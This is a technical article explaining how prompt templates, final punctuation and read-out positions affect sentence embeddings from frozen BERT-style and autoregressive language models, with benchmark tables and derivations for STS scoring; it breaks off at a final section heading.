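# Prompt sensitivity in frozen language-model features, and how far prompts should be tuned

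## How a frozen language model turns a prompted text into features

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. People also use them, without further training, to turn a text into a vector, a list of numbers that a computer can compare, cluster or classify. This vector is called the text's features or embedding, and a model whose pretrained weights are left unchanged is called frozen. People often put the text inside a prompt first, because the wording around the text affects how good the vector is.

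The punctuation at the end of a prompt can have a puzzlingly large effect on how well a frozen model's features perform. In *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (Zhang, Chang and Li, 2024), Google's 2018 model BERT scored about 27 on a standard test of sentence similarity when the prompt ended without punctuation, and about 78 when the same prompt ended in an exclamation mark. The weights and test sentences were the same in both cases.

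### From a sentence to a vector

*Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) describes the procedure as two functions. The first puts a text x, such as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat", into a prompt, x′ = p(x). The second turns the prompt into a vector, r = emb(x′).

The function p is a template: fixed words and punctuation, with a slot for the text. A common one for BERT is *This sentence: "X" means MASK.* Here X is the slot, and MASK stands for the special symbol that covers a hidden word during BERT's training. With the slot filled, the prompt becomes *This sentence: "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" means MASK.*

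A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 and splits rarer words into parts. It also adds the symbols CLS at the start and SEP at the end. The example becomes fewer than twenty tokens, and the final full stop is a token just as "summer" is. WordPiece drops spaces, as *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out, so a stray space before a word makes no difference to BERT, though it can change the tokens in other models.

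Each token enters the network as a vector, 768 numbers long in the base version of BERT, which encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers then revise these vectors one after another. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, set out the arithmetic. In every layer each token i has a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, all computed from its current vector by learned linear maps. The layer works out how much token i draws on token j:

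a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √f) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √f)

where f is the length of the key vectors. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. (The network does this several times in parallel, with different maps, and joins the results.) The layer adds the outcome to the token's old vector and passes it through a small feed-forward network. The vectors that leave a layer are its hidden states.

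For any token i, the attention weights a_ij sum to one, so adding an exclamation mark to the prompt takes some weight away from the tokens already there. The altered vectors then feed the next layer, where the same thing happens again. This is how a template affects the features. *CoT-BERT* (Zhang, Chang and Li, 2023) describes this effect for the mask token, whose output vector depends on the template through attention and may lose some of the text's meaning as a result. The formula does not determine the size of the effect, and would also be consistent with one punctuation mark shifting the score by only a tenth of a point.

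The last layer outputs one vector per token, but emb has to return a single vector for the whole text. This requires choosing a read-out position, which is the token or set of tokens whose hidden state will represent the text. The right choice depends on the kind of model.

### Masked and autoregressive models

BERT and its successor RoBERTa are masked models. Training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the words on both sides. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary language modelling, which uses only the words on the left. Attention in a masked model therefore runs in both directions, so every hidden state can draw on the entire prompt. The model's output layer converts the hidden state at the mask into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The template above is a sentence whose missing word would have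 to mean what the text means, and the features are the hidden state that the model would use to predict that word.

GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Mistral are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token from the text before it. In their case, a_ij in the formula above is zero whenever token j comes after token i, so the hidden state at position k contains no information from later tokens.

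*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The hidden states for "She loves summer" are the same in both, because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the words that change the meaning come later. Averaging over all the tokens therefore makes the two sentences look more alike than they are. A true paraphrase of the first sentence, "Summer is her favorite but not the temp", opens with different words, so its similarity score doesn't get the same increase.

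In an autoregressive model, only template words placed before the text can alter the hidden states of the text tokens. Rewriting the end of the template therefore doesn't change the features if they are an average over the text tokens alone. In BERT, words at both ends of the template can affect every token.

In an autoregressive model, only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, so templates for these models tend to end with a cue for a summary, such as *This sentence: "X" means in one word:"*. The features are then the hidden state at the final quotation mark, which the model would use to predict the one word.

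There is some direct evidence that a punctuation mark can carry the meaning of a sentence, even in ordinary text. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that swap hidden states between two prompts at chosen tokens and check whether the model's output changes to match. In GPT-2, swapping the whole first sentence worked in the earliest layers and then largely stopped working. At about the layer where it stopped, swapping only that sentence's full stop worked best. These results suggest that the sentence's content moves into its full stop, though the paper offers this as a hypothesis. Google's Gemma showed almost no sensitivity to swaps at that full stop, so the effect is not universal.

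### Read-out positions

Four read-outs cover most of the literature. Write h_t for the hidden state at token t.

| Read-out | Features | In a masked model | In an autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | h at the mask | draws on the whole prompt | not available |
| Last token | h at the final token | rarely used | the only token that draws on the whole prompt |
| Mean over tokens | (1/n) Σ h_t over n tokens | every term draws on the whole prompt | early terms lack later words |
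| CLS | h at the opening symbol | draws on the whole prompt | no counterpart; a first token draws on itself alone |

For GPT-2, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also use a weighted mean that gives more weight to later tokens, whose vectors reflect more of the text. Other options are to take the vectors from an earlier layer or to average the first and last layers.

A token that can draw on the whole prompt may still not hold a usable summary of it. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that BERT's CLS token averages 29.19 on similarity tests, against 54.81 for the mean over tokens, with no template in either case, even though CLS was used in training to predict whether one sentence follows another. The last token of an autoregressive model has a different weakness. The last-token read-out was accurate on Springer and colleagues' synthetic sentences, but it no longer performed well when they appended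 one random token to each sentence.

How much the template matters also depends on the read-out. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius compared the short BERT template above with a longer one that presents the text as a dictionary entry and contains three mask tokens. The longer template raised the average similarity score from 63.4 to 69.3 when the vector was taken at the mask tokens, but only from 61.3 to 62.3 when it was the mean over tokens. A statement that a model "is sensitive to prompts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the vector was obtained.

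### Scoring the features

Direct inference uses the vectors as they come. For two texts with features u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The test data consist of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, which compares only the order of the pairs. With n pairs and no ties,

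ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between pair i's rank in the human ratings and its rank in the cosines. Multiplied by 100, this is the STS score, after "semantic textual similarity". *Sentence-BERT* prefers it to the more familiar Pearson correlation, which also depends on the spacing between the values, on the ground that Pearson suits the task badly.

An invented example with four pairs shows how the score behaves when the template changes. Ranks are in brackets.

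| Pair | Human rating | Cosine, template A | Cosine, template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 (1) | 0.95 (1) | 0.94 (2) |
| 2 | 3.5 (2) | 0.92 (3) | 0.91 (4) |
| 3 | 2.0 (3) | 0.93 (2) | 0.95 (1) |
| 4 | 0.5 (4) | 0.90 (4) | 0.92 (3) |

Under template A, the squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 and the STS score is 80. Under template B, they sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0 and the score is 0, even though no cosine similarity differs by more than 0.02 between the two templates.

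Cosines this close together also occur outside the example. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, averaged last-layer hidden states for 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found a mean cosine between different sentences of 0.96 in RoBERTa and 0.49 in the lower-case version of BERT. When cosines are as crowded as RoBERTa's, small shifts can reorder many pairs. But crowding alone doesn't make features bad, because Spearman correlation depends only on how pairs are ranked, and Jiang and colleagues argue that crowding isn't the main fault. Their evidence is that BERT's input vectors, averaged before they pass through any layer, are more crowded than its last-layer vectors (0.83 against 0.49) but still score higher (56.0 against 52.6).

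Using only four pairs also exaggerates the swings. BERT went from 27 to 78 on a set of 1,500 pairs, where a gap that large requires reordering pairs throughout the set.

The other way to score features is to train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one such as logistic regression, that learns a weight for each number in the vector from labelled examples. The language model stays frozen. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The score is the probe's accuracy on a task such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Because the probe can weight some directions heavily and ignore others, it can make up for faults in the features that cosine similarity cannot correct. In the figures that Jiang and colleagues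 list for seven classification tasks, BERT's mean and CLS read-outs reach 84.94 and 84.66. They differ by only 0.28 points, compared with 26 under direct inference.

### The benchmarks

Most work on similarity uses seven English STS datasets. Five come from annual competitions held between 2012 and 2016. The sixth, STS-B, contains 8,628 sentence pairs selected from the competitions up to 2017 and has its own training, development and test sets. The seventh, SICK-R, measures relatedness. Human ratings run from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (equivalence). Test sets range from 1,186 pairs (2016) to 4,927 (SICK-R), and papers commonly report the unweighted average of the seven scores. The protocol is still used on models newer than BERT's generation. *Token Prepending* (2024) applies it to a Llama 2 model with about sixty times as many parameters.

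The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is broader. Springer and colleagues describe its English part as 56 datasets covering seven kinds of task: classification, clustering, pair classification, reranking, retrieval, STS and summarization. Its classification tasks train a classifier on the features, while its STS and retrieval tasks compare the vectors directly, so an MTEB average mixes the two scoring methods.

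### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score varies over prompts that are all reasonable for the same task. Suppose k such prompts give scores s_1, …, s_k with mean m. The usual measures are:

range = max(s_i) − min(s_i)

standard deviation = √( Σ (s_i − m)² / (k − 1) )

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / m

Stankevičius and Lukoševičius report average STS scores of 63.4, 63.4, 70.4, 69.6 and 69.3 for five BERT templates. These scores have a range of 7.0, a mean of 67.2, a standard deviation of 3.5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.052.

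Each measure can mislead. The range can only grow or stay the same as more prompts are tried, so a range over five prompts is not comparable to a range over five hundred. The coefficient of variation is meant for comparing tasks with different score levels, but it assumes that a score of zero means no information. On a balanced two-way task, guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the mean accuracy is 60% and the standard deviation is 2 points, the coefficient is only 0.033, but the standard deviation is a fifth of the 10 points that the features add over guessing.

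Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on which prompts count as "reasonable". In the BERT experiment with different final characters, the range is about 50 points if the set includes the template without punctuation and about 4 if it does not. Someone who considers it unreasonable to omit the full stop can therefore call BERT fairly stable based on the same data.

Two other kinds of variation are easy to confuse with variation from the prompt. The first comes from random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Direct inference with a frozen model involves no chance, so the same prompt gives the same vectors every time. Seeds matter once somebody trains something. Jiang and colleagues retrained SimCSE, a method that fine-tunes BERT on unlabelled sentences, with ten seeds, and its STS average ranged from 73.50 to 76.64. The average for their own method ranged only from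 78.33 to 78.86. Such figures are a useful yardstick, but a narrow spread over seeds doesn't show how another template would have performed. Testing that requires varying the prompt itself, as Springer and colleagues did when they drew prompts with random changes of wording, punctuation and capitals.

The remaining kind is sensitivity to the input text. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) finds that BERT's vector for the same punctuation mark differs widely between two paraphrases of a sentence, most of all for commas and full stops. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023), which represents a text by its likely continuations, notes that "The dog ate the bone" has different continuations with and without a full stop, and that similarity scores agree better with human ratings once every sentence ends with one. Some change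 in the features may be right when the punctuation belongs to the text, since a finished sentence and an unfinished one are not quite the same, but a full stop in the template leaves the text unchanged.

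## Templates for masked models

The template *This sentence: "X" means MASK.* comes from *PromptBERT*, in which Jiang and colleagues tried to get better features out of BERT. The usual method, averaging the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, gave the twelve-layer network an average STS score of 52.57 on the seven datasets. GloVe, a 2014 method that gives every word one fixed vector whatever its context, scored higher, at 61.32.

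### From the slot to the mask

*PromptBERT* takes the last-layer hidden state at the mask as the features. Jiang and colleagues also tried a read-out based on the words that BERT predicts there. If P(v) is the probability of word v, and w_v is the vector with which v enters the network, the features are

h = Σ P(v) w_v / Σ P(v)

with both sums running over the k most probable words. For "the man is playing the guitar." the top five are *guitar*, *song*, *music*, *guitarist* and *bass*, so the features are mostly a blend of the vectors for words like these. With k = 200 this read-out averaged 56.19, against 67.85 for the hidden state itself.

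They wrote their templates by hand and scored each one on the 1,500 pairs in the STS-B development set. They first varied the words between the sentence and the mask, kept the best version, and then varied the text before and around the sentence.

| Template | STS-B development score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| *X MASK.* | 39.34 | – |
| *X is MASK.* | 47.26 | +7.92 |
| *X mean MASK.* | 53.94 | +6.68 |
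| *X means MASK.* | 63.56 | +9.62 |
| *This X means MASK.* | 64.19 | +0.63 |
| *This sentence of X means MASK.* | 68.97 | +4.78 |
| *This sentence of "X" means MASK.* | 70.19 | +1.22 |
| *This sentence: "X" means MASK.* | 73.44 | +3.25 |

The last template scores 34.10 points above the first. The largest single gain came from changing *mean* to *means*. Most of the changes that helped also made the prompt better English, as one might expect with a model trained to fill gaps in ordinary text. However, *This X means MASK.* is hardly grammatical and still did slightly better than *X means MASK.* The search was greedy: each step built on the best template so far. The table therefore doesn't show what the colon or the quotation marks would add to other templates.

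On the test sets, the best template compares with the plain average as follows.

| Test set | Mean over tokens, no template | Template, mask token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 30.87 | 60.96 | 30.09 |
| STS13 | 59.89 | 73.83 | 13.94 |
| STS14 | 47.73 | 62.18 | 14.45 |
| STS15 | 60.29 | 71.54 | 11.25 |
| STS16 | 63.73 | 68.68 | 4.95 |
| STS-B | 47.29 | 70.60 | 23.31 |
| SICK-R | 58.22 | 67.16 | 8.94 |
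| Average | 52.57 | 67.85 | 15.28 |

The template helped on every dataset, but STS12 and STS-B supply half of the total gain, and STS16 rose by only 5 points. The plain average is also a weak opponent. Whitening, which transforms the averaged vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread, reached 66.28 with no template at all. (Templates made of learned vectors instead of words went higher, to 73.59, but they require training.)

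Stankevičius and Lukoševičius tested the same template and found a smaller benefit. On eight datasets, the seven above and a newer one, the mask read-out averaged 63.4. Without a template, the last-layer mean scored 53.2, but a mean over the first and last layers scored 61.3, only two points below the mask read-out. Something else in the set-up probably differed from *PromptBERT* too, because the newer dataset would have to score about 32 to lower the average from 67.85 to 63.4 on its own.

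Their results also show that the template improves the features of other tokens as well as the mask token. The last-layer mean over all tokens scored 53.2 without the template and 61.3 with it. With their longer dictionary template, the mean scored 62.3, or 58.7 when they left out the mask tokens, so the other tokens supplied more than half of the gain. For clustering, where an algorithm sorts texts into groups, the mask token with the short template gave 45.5% accuracy, below the 50.6% from the mean without any template.

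### The final punctuation mark

All eight hand-written templates in the search end in a full stop. In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) deleted the full stop from the best template, and the development score fell from 73.44 to 33.89. That is below the 39.34 of the bare *X MASK.*, so deleting one character lowered the score by more than all the added wording had raised it.

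Zhang and colleagues then tried a wider range of endings on the same 1,500 pairs. They also used up to four masks in a row, and averaged the masks' hidden states when there was more than one.

| Ending | 1 mask | 2 masks | 3 masks | 4 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.21 | – | – | – |
| SEP | 32.54 | – | – | – |
| Full stop | 73.61 | 73.94 | 74.50 | 71.83 |
| Question mark | 75.32 | 75.19 | 75.37 | 73.62 |
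| Exclamation mark | 77.59 | 76.55 | 75.99 | 73.45 |

Their 73.61 for the standard template is close to the original 73.44. The two scores without punctuation, 27.21 and 33.89, differ more, possibly because of the SEP symbol that BERT's tokenizer normally adds. If the "none" row leaves it out and the 2023 experiment left it in, the right comparison for 33.89 is 32.54.

Differences of a few tenths of a point in this table mean little. The standard error of a correlation ρ over n pairs is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n, or 0.012 for ρ = 0.74 and n = 1,500, which is 1.2 points on the STS scale. All templates are scored on the same pairs, so the difference between two templates has less sampling error than that figure suggests, but a gap of less than a point is still weak evidence. The 4-point gap between the exclamation mark and the full stop is stronger evidence, and sampling error cannot explain the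 46-point gap between the full stop and nothing in its place.

### Does the full stop ask for one word?

In the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues proposed that the full stop restricts BERT to a one-word answer. If the sentence ends right after the mask, the hidden word has to complete it alone, and a good completion is a word that sums up X. Without the full stop, the mask could be the start of a longer explanation. The first word of an explanation is often something like *the*, which carries almost none of the meaning. (For autoregressive models they wrote the restriction into the prompt, as *in one word*.)

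The size of the drop supports this idea, and so does earlier practice. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested whether BERT could complete sentences such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", and put a full stop and SEP after the mask to make a single word more likely than the start of a phrase. This was a precaution in the test's design, so it shows that the idea is a natural one but doesn't measure the effect.

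The one-word idea doesn't explain why the full stop is the worst of the three marks. An exclamation mark closes the sentence just as firmly, and so restricts the mask to one word too, but it scores 4 points higher. A full stop isn't enough either, since *X is MASK.* also leaves room for only one word and scored 47.26.

Results with several masks challenge the one-word idea more directly. With masks placed before a full stop, the score rose from 73.61 with one mask to 73.94 with two and 74.50 with three, though it should have fallen if limiting the model to one word matters. When Stankevičius and Lukoševičius added a second mask to the short template, the score stayed at 63.4. Their best template for similarity, *This sentence: "X" means "MASK MASK" and is about MASK.*, has three masks and reached 70.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the one-word idea does not always hold for models like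 BERT.

That conclusion seems right, but these results are weaker evidence against the idea than they first appear. A mask stands for a token, which may be only part of a word, so two masks can still stand for one word. Averaging several hidden states may also improve the features enough to hide a loss from the looser prompt. With the exclamation mark, which gave the highest score, each additional mask made the result worse.

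Another explanation, still a conjecture, fits the table at least as well. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where a passage usually ends in a punctuation mark. When the mask comes last before SEP, the most likely token there is therefore a full stop, whatever the sentence in the slot means, and the hidden state at the mask would then vary less with the meaning. A closing punctuation mark fills that final place and leaves the mask free for a content word. This would explain why all three punctuation marks work, why SEP doesn't, and why a second or third mask does little harm. It wouldn't explain the advantage of the exclamation mark.

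To distinguish between the two explanations, one could delete the full stop and list the most probable tokens at the mask. Articles and other opening words would favour the one-word explanation, and punctuation would favour the alternative.

Another possibility is that the closing mark stores part of the sentence's content, as the full stop seems to do in GPT-2, and the mask token picks it up through attention. A further experiment in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* found that setting the full stop's activations to zero in GPT-2's early layers hurt accuracy, and that from about layer 7 a later question mark seemed to hold the information instead. But the effect is not universal, and GPT-2's attention covers only earlier tokens, so BERT would have to be tested separately.

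### Frequent words and the empty template

Jiang and colleagues read the features at the mask for a different reason. They argued that averaging suffers from a bias in BERT's input vectors, which cluster by token frequency and by whether a token begins or continues a word, as well as by meaning. To test this, they averaged the input vectors after removing punctuation, word pieces and the 36 most frequent tokens. BERT's score rose from 56.02 to 63.10, and RoBERTa's from 55.88 to 67.64.

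The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that the vectors are biased. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius removed the same kinds of token from a model that gives every token a random vector, which can't encode frequency, and the score still rose from 50.3 to 63.7. Words such as *the* and *of* occur in most sentences and do little to distinguish them, so leaving them out improves the average even when nothing is wrong with their vectors.

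A training experiment in *PromptBERT* gives better support. BERT uses one table of word vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the prediction task distorts the table. They trained two small-scale models that differed only in whether reading and prediction shared a table. The input vectors scored 45.68 with a shared table and 49.41 with separate ones.

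The template can introduce a bias, because its words push the prediction at the mask in the same direction for every sentence. For example, *no* and *yes* are among BERT's five most likely words for "the man is playing the piano." Template denoising tries to remove this bias by also running the template through BERT with the slot empty, but with its tokens' positions numbered as if the sentence were still there. The denoised features are h − ĥ, where h is the vector at the mask with the sentence in place and ĥ is the vector at the mask with the slot empty.

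The effect on the predicted words follows from the output layer. Leaving aside a small transformation that comes first, the layer gives word v a probability proportional to exp(w_v · h + c_v), where c_v is a constant for that word. With h − ĥ in place of h, this becomes

exp(w_v · h + c_v) / exp(w_v · ĥ)

Words that the template favours regardless of the sentence have a large divisor, so they drop down the list. For the piano sentence, *pianist*, *pianos*, *playing* and *guitar* replaced *no*, *yes*, *music* and *bass*. The read-out that averages the top 200 words improved from 56.19 to 60.39.

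The mask read-out got slightly worse, from 67.85 to 67.43. The subtraction moves the vectors of all sentences of the same length by the same amount, which evidently did not improve the ranking of the pairs. An empty pair of quotation marks is also an input with its own sensible completion, such as *nothing*, so ĥ may be a poor estimate of what the template contributes when the slot holds a sentence. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius had more success with a correction computed from the data. They adjusted each feature so that its values spread evenly over the dataset, which raised the short template's score at the mask from 63.4 to 65.6.

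Jiang and colleagues therefore used denoising only while fine-tuning BERT. They fine-tuned it with contrastive training, which pulls two versions of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. With a different template for each version, denoising raised the average over ten seeds from 78.19 to 78.54 for BERT and from 78.17 to 79.15 for RoBERTa. The gain for BERT is close to the variation between seeds. In *CoT-BERT*, Zhang and colleagues filled the empty slot with one padding symbol for each token in the sentence. In their system, BERT scored 78.69 without denoising, 78.89 with the original method and 79.40 with padding.

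Such training also removes most of the dependence on the template. *CoT-BERT* uses the two-part prompt *The sentence of "X" means MASK, so it can be summarized as MASK.* and compares it with five variants, one of which replaces the first half with the unrelated sentence "Penguin is a flightless bird". After training, all six scored between 78.44 and 79.40, a range of less than a point, compared with 34 points in the frozen model. The comparison isn't exact, since these six templates are all longer and more carefully worded than *X MASK.*

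### Newer encoders

These experiments used two small, old models, BERT-base (2018, 110 million parameters) and RoBERTa-base (2019, 123 million parameters), and the table of endings covers only BERT-base. The preferred wording differs slightly even between these two models. On the development set, Jiang and colleagues chose double quotation marks for BERT and single ones for RoBERTa.

ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from late 2024, is the obvious model on which to repeat the tests, but no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so on it or its successors. Researchers now mostly compare encoders after some training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) fine-tunes each model on a million examples of search queries with matching and non-matching passages, then averages over tokens. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) includes a comparison with frozen encoders,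 but trains a small module on top to combine the token vectors. Neither procedure would show whether the features of a frozen ModernBERT depend on a full stop in the template.

The mask token is still in use. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) trains BERT-like models to follow instructions and give their answers at the mask, which directly follows a special token marking the answer's position. The training examples present similar tasks in many different wordings, on the assumption that this variety helps the model generalize. The frozen BERT template is now used mainly as a baseline. For example, *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) compares it with methods for much larger autoregressive models.

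Some evidence suggests that newer encoders also give poor features without tuning. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for sorting texts into categories without training examples, ModernBERT-large had an average F1 of 0.27 out of 1. A smaller ModernBERT tuned for embeddings reached 0.59. A good template might close part of that gap, as it did for BERT, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

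## Templates for autoregressive models

GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Mistral have no mask token, so people usually take the features from the last token of a prompt that ends in a cue for a summary. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with the mean over tokens on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, averaging scores over the seven STS datasets. Adding a template that ends in such a cue raised the last token's score from 31.88 to 74.88, but the mean's only from 47.06 to 51.51. The last token therefore scored lower than the mean without the template and higher with it.

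### Why the next word matters

An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the hidden state h at the last token. Much as in BERT, the probability P(v) of token v is proportional to exp(w_v · h), where w_v is the output layer's vector for v.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log P(x), where x is the token that actually came next. This loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

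w_x − Σ_v P(v) w_v

so training pulls h towards the vector of the token that followed and away from the vectors of the tokens that the model expected. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) draws the consequence for features: two texts with different meanings can get similar vectors if they are likely to continue in the same way.

That probably explains the 31.88. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "The committee postponed the vote" have unrelated meanings, but a full stop is a likely next token after both. A good template makes the next token depend on what the sentence means.

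Features from such templates point towards meaningful words. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying text embeddings by the output layer's token vectors, and finds that the embeddings align with key tokens of the text.

### The PromptEOL template

The standard template comes from the 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who called it PromptEOL, for "explicit one-word limitation":

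*This sentence: "X" means in one word: "*

They started from the BERT template with its ending removed, *This sentence: "X" means*, and added two things.

The first is *in one word*, which states the limit they thought BERT's full stop implied. For "A jockey riding a horse.", the hidden state under the full template had its largest dot product with the vector for *Equestrian*. When they removed *in one word*, the top word was *The*, which could begin an explanation of almost any sentence. This example shows only which word scored highest. The hidden state could still contain information about the jockey, in the scores of less likely words or in parts of the vector that barely affect the prediction.

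The second addition is the colon and the open quotation mark. After *in one word*, the next token could easily be punctuation, so Jiang and colleagues put the punctuation in the prompt to prevent that. The same two marks introduce the sentence at the start of the prompt, so the prompt already contains an example of text following them. This resembles the conjecture that the full stop in BERT's template fills a place where the model would otherwise predict punctuation.

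The two additions raised the average STS score by 0.9 to 8.4 points at all eight tested sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. Because both additions were made at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Twelve wordings on Llama 3

A later experiment isolates the effect of the phrase *in one word* in the prompt. Yamada and Zhang (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*, wanted features to reflect one chosen aspect of a text, such as the animal in a picture caption or what it is doing. Their method, PonTE, names that aspect in the prompt. The test data are pairs of texts, each with a condition and a human rating of how similar the texts are in that respect.

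They tried twelve templates on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. All end in a colon and an opening quotation mark, as in *Express this text "X" in one word in terms of C: "*, where C is the condition. The scores below are Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, on 2,840 validation pairs.

| Opening and link to the condition | No *in one word* | *in one word* before the condition | *in one word* after the condition |
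|---|---|---|---|
| *This text … means*, *in terms of* | 18.8 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| *This text … means*, *with respect to* | 18.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| *Express this text*, *in terms of* | 19.8 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| *Express this text*, *with respect to* | 19.1 | 36.4 | 30.4 |

With the punctuation held fixed, *in one word* adds 7 to 18 points, so it accounts for much of the template's effect in this setting. Neither paper tests *in one word* without the colon and quotation mark.

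The effects also aren't additive. *Express this text* adds only a point without *in one word*, but 9 to 11 points when *in one word* comes before the condition. Yamada and Zhang suggest that an instruction suits an instruction-tuned model, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the instruction helps so little without *in one word*.

*In terms of* and *with respect to* mean practically the same thing, but the choice between them changes the score by 0.7 to 3.1 points. A correlation of 0.28 over 2,840 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The 3.1-point gap between 28.2 and 25.1 is less likely to be noise, because both templates were tested on the same pairs.

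The wording of the condition matters too. When Yamada and Zhang grouped Amazon reviews by number of stars, agreement with the true groups was 34.1 out of 100 with the wording "the star rating" and 21.3 with "the five-level rating".

Reducing a text to one word can also hide differences between texts. In one pair, the first text describes a man in a shirt and tie, and the second describes a man in a dress coat, suit and tie. People rated the pair's similarity 2 out of 5. The model predicted *Formal* as the next word for both, and their cosine similarity, rescaled to roughly the same range, was 4.52.

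### Three templates before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the one-word limit is necessary at all. They compared PromptEOL with two templates that leave it out:

- PromptSTH: *This sentence: "X" means something*
- PromptSUM: *This sentence: "X" can be summarized as*

In each case the features were the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The test covered four models of about seven billion parameters, first frozen and then after fine-tuning with each template. The figures are averages over the seven STS datasets.

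| Model | Template | Direct inference | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | PromptEOL | 72.10 | 85.52 |
| | PromptSTH | 56.82 | 85.51 |
| | PromptSUM | 68.40 | 85.57 |
| LLaMA 7B | PromptEOL | 68.76 | 85.48 |
| | PromptSTH | 52.48 | 85.40 |
| | PromptSUM | 53.78 | 85.47 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | PromptEOL | 70.03 | 85.40 |
| | PromptSTH | 55.08 | 85.31 |
| | PromptSUM | 46.61 | 85.53 |
| Mistral 7B | PromptEOL | 73.32 | 85.50 |
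| | PromptSTH | 58.94 | 85.66 |
| | PromptSUM | 61.91 | 85.83 |

In the frozen models, the best and worst of the three templates differ by 14 to 23 points. PromptEOL always scores highest, and the reasoning about the next word suggests why. In PromptSTH, *something* already occupies the place where the meaning should go, so the last hidden state predicts whatever comes after *something*. PromptSUM leaves the place open, but *follows* or *a* would fit there for almost any sentence. This reasoning doesn't explain every result, since PromptSUM scores higher than PromptSTH on three models but 8 points lower on LLaMA 2.

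Fine-tuning cuts the range to between 0.06 and 0.33 points. It used contrastive training on about 276,000 triplets, each with a sentence, a similar one and a dissimilar one. For sentence i in a batch of N, with features h_i, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j ( exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁻)/τ) ) ]

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the features of the similar and dissimilar sentences and τ is a constant. The loss depends on the features only through their cosines, so training improves the same quantity that the benchmark uses.

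The results suggest that the templates differ mainly in how well they expose a sentence's meaning to cosine similarity, and that training removes this difference. If so, LLaMA 2 had captured the sentences' meaning under PromptSUM even though it scored 46.61. The experiment can't fully establish this, because fine-tuning changes the computation throughout the network. Information that the frozen model left elsewhere may reach the last token only after fine-tuning.

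There is another possible reason why the trained scores lie so close together. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Pcc-tuning*, argue that contrastive training has a ceiling, because it only teaches a model to separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Suppose a model does this perfectly, putting the top half of n pairs in one class and the bottom half in the other, with no order inside each class. If tied pairs share their average rank, the squared rank differences sum to n(n² − 4)/48. Putting this into the usual formula for Spearman's ρ gives

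1 − (n² − 4) / (8(n² − 1))

which approaches 0.875 as n grows, or 87.5 on the STS scale. That formula is exact only without ties, though, and here almost everything is tied. Correlating the ranks directly gives √3/2, or 86.6.

Either way it isn't a strict limit, since a trained model still produces graded cosines and can order pairs within a class. Two further results suggest that a ceiling isn't the whole explanation. First, training leaves other differences intact. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT 6.7B, PromptEOL reached 85.82 and the plain *means* template 85.54, but the average over tokens reached only 82.71. Second, *Pcc-tuning* raised the scores to between 86.86 and 87.86 with a second round of training on 5,398 human-rated pairs, and the three templates stayed within about 0.3 points of each other on every model.

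### Prefixes, layers and read-outs

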